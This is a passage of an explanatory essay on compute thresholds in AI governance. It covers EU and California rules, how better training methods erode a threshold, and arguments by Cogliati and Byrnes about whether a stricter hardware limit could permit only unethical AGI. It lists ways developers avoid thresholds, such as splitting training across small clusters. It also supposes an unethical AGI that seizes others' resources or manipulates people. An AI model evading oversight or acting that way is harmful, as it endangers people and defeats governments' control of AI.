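Existing laws also use training computation, but mostly to decide which developers have extra duties. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then evaluate its safety and have people try to make it misbehave (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). These rules became enforceable in August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act that summer but kept the rules for the largest models on schedule (Mondaq, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*). California's law on frontier AI developers, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations.

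| Training computation | What happens above it | Time to reach it on an ESP32-S3 at top speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval and monitoring (MIRI's proposal) | 300,000 years |
| 10^24 | Prohibition (MIRI's proposal) | 30 million years |
| 10^25 | Extra safety duties (EU law) | 300 million years |
| 10^26 | Safety and reporting duties for developers (California law) | 3 billion years |
| 10^27 | Prohibition (Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals) | 30 billion years |

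None of these rules would ever apply to training on a microcontroller, and none covers a chip that runs a model somebody else trained. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing thresholds and finds that they apply only to training, not to inference. MIRI's agreement would also let people keep using existing models, because developers have released many of them for anyone to download and nobody could recall them.

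### How better methods erode a threshold

A fixed threshold gets weaker as training methods improve, because developers can get the same capability from less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Governments therefore have to keep lowering the threshold, and eventually a dangerous training run fits on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

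Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 10^26 operations today, the top of Cannell's range for a human-level one. If the requirement falls threefold each year, it will reach MIRI's 10^24 limit in just over four years and 10^22, below which nobody would be monitoring, in just over eight. If it falls sixtyfold each year, it will reach the first threshold in about one year and the second in just over two. A single RTX 4090 gaming card could do the training in under a year after roughly ten years of progress at the slow rate, or two and a half at the fast one. The ESP32-S3 microcontroller could do it in four weeks after 22 years at the slow rate, or six at the fast one. Neither rate can continue forever, and the fast one may not last even six years. But on any steady trend, the gaming card could train a dangerous system long before the microcontroller could.

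Developers can also avoid a threshold without inventing anything. They can train a small model on a large one's answers. They can adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). They can let a model work longer on each question. Or they can split the training among clusters that are each too small to require reporting. Rahman recommends that governments counter this last method by tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and registering clusters by memory as well as speed.

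The EU's law addresses some of this by requiring the European Commission to update the threshold when algorithms or hardware improve. But some of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted this to spare local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026, tens of models were about to cross the existing threshold and the Commission hadn't committed to changing it. Raising it would reduce the paperwork, but it would also exempt models more capable than those the EU had in mind when it chose the number.

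### Whether a lower limit can be more dangerous

Cogliati argues in *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* that a stricter hardware limit can be less safe than a looser one. He reasons that there must be some minimum hardware needed to run an AGI, and some minimum needed to run an ethical AGI, meaning one that can correctly choose actions that don't harm others. The ethical minimum is probably higher, because anyone who had the smallest possible ethical AGI could make it smaller by deleting parts, such as the part that works out which atoms other beings are already using, and letting it take whatever atoms it can.

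If an ethical AGI needs more hardware than an unethical one, a limit set between the two minimums would allow only unethical AGIs. Cogliati concedes that the gap could vanish if ethics is easy to add, or if every AGI works out ethics more or less automatically.

One commenter didn't see why the gap mattered, arguing that if the limit is high enough to allow a superintelligence, everyone dies whether or not an ethical one would also have fitted. Cogliati replied that this is true only if a superintelligence that somebody happens to create is practically certain to be unethical. If people would otherwise have, say, a 10% chance of surviving, a limit inside the gap removes that chance. The commenter thought the real chance was infinitesimal.

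Another objection was that the ethical minimum falls as people learn more. It is effectively infinite today because nobody can build an ethical AGI. Research into how AI systems work might lower it from a thousand times the basic minimum to only twice as much, and a ban could provide time for that research. Cogliati answered that he meant the lowest level possible with any technology, which is fixed, though perhaps nobody can determine it. He agreed that things would be quite different once people knew how to make an ethical AGI.

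Cogliati's argument is about what happens if somebody creates an AGI. The total risk also depends on how likely that is, and he says that more computing power makes it more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody creates an AGI and a 90% chance that it would be unethical, which makes the overall risk 45%. A limit inside the gap raises the second figure to 100%, but if it halves the first, the overall risk falls to 25%. With these numbers, the limit increases the overall risk only if the chance that somebody creates an AGI stays above 45%.

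The gap may also be narrow, because an AI that manipulates people already needs to know a lot about what they want and what hurts them, and an ethical AI could use much of the same knowledge. A few extra megabytes for ethics might matter on a board with 24 MB but would hardly matter on a gaming PC.

### If a gaming PC is enough

Byrnes thinks that whether a microcontroller could run a dangerous AI doesn't change what anyone should do, so he declines to argue about 286s in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He is 75% confident that one RTX 4090 can run a human-level AI. If it can, the technology will be "abundant and ungovernable" unless governments resort to something like totalitarian surveillance, and the same is true if much weaker hardware is enough. About 130,000 RTX 4090s had been sold by early 2023, apparently mostly to people with gaming PCs.

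Byrnes considers the reply that large computers will always run smarter AIs than small ones, so responsible organisations with data centres could keep careless people with gaming PCs in check. He doubts they would, because governments and universities employ many clever people yet haven't managed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. An AI able to design a new pandemic is also a threat even if a smarter one exists elsewhere.

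A second reply is that the first human-level AI will be so inefficient that it barely runs on the world's largest cluster, and that people can worry later, with that AI's help, about AI that runs on gaming PCs. Byrnes answers that far more people experiment on small clusters than on huge ones, so a startup or university group might well find the new method first.

A control on hardware can still work for a while even if Byrnes is right about the gaming PC, because his 75% estimate is for running a finished program, which somebody has to train first. If training takes a data centre, inspectors have a chance to stop it until the finished program is on the internet. If it takes only a small cluster, as Byrnes expects, they may never have that chance. Cogliati concludes in *Is it possible to prevent AGI?* that preventing AGI would require restricting research as well as computers, and that information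 is even harder to restrict than hardware.

Whether a microcontroller would be enough also matters slightly more than Byrnes allows. A desperate enough government could try to register or confiscate every powerful graphics card, at enormous cost, and people would still have computers for most of what they do now. Cogliati writes that he would gladly swap his own PC for a 512 KB machine with a slow internet connection if that removed the danger. If a chip costing a few dollars could run a dangerous machine intelligence, even that swap wouldn't help, because governments would also have to remove the computers from washing machines, cars and light switches.
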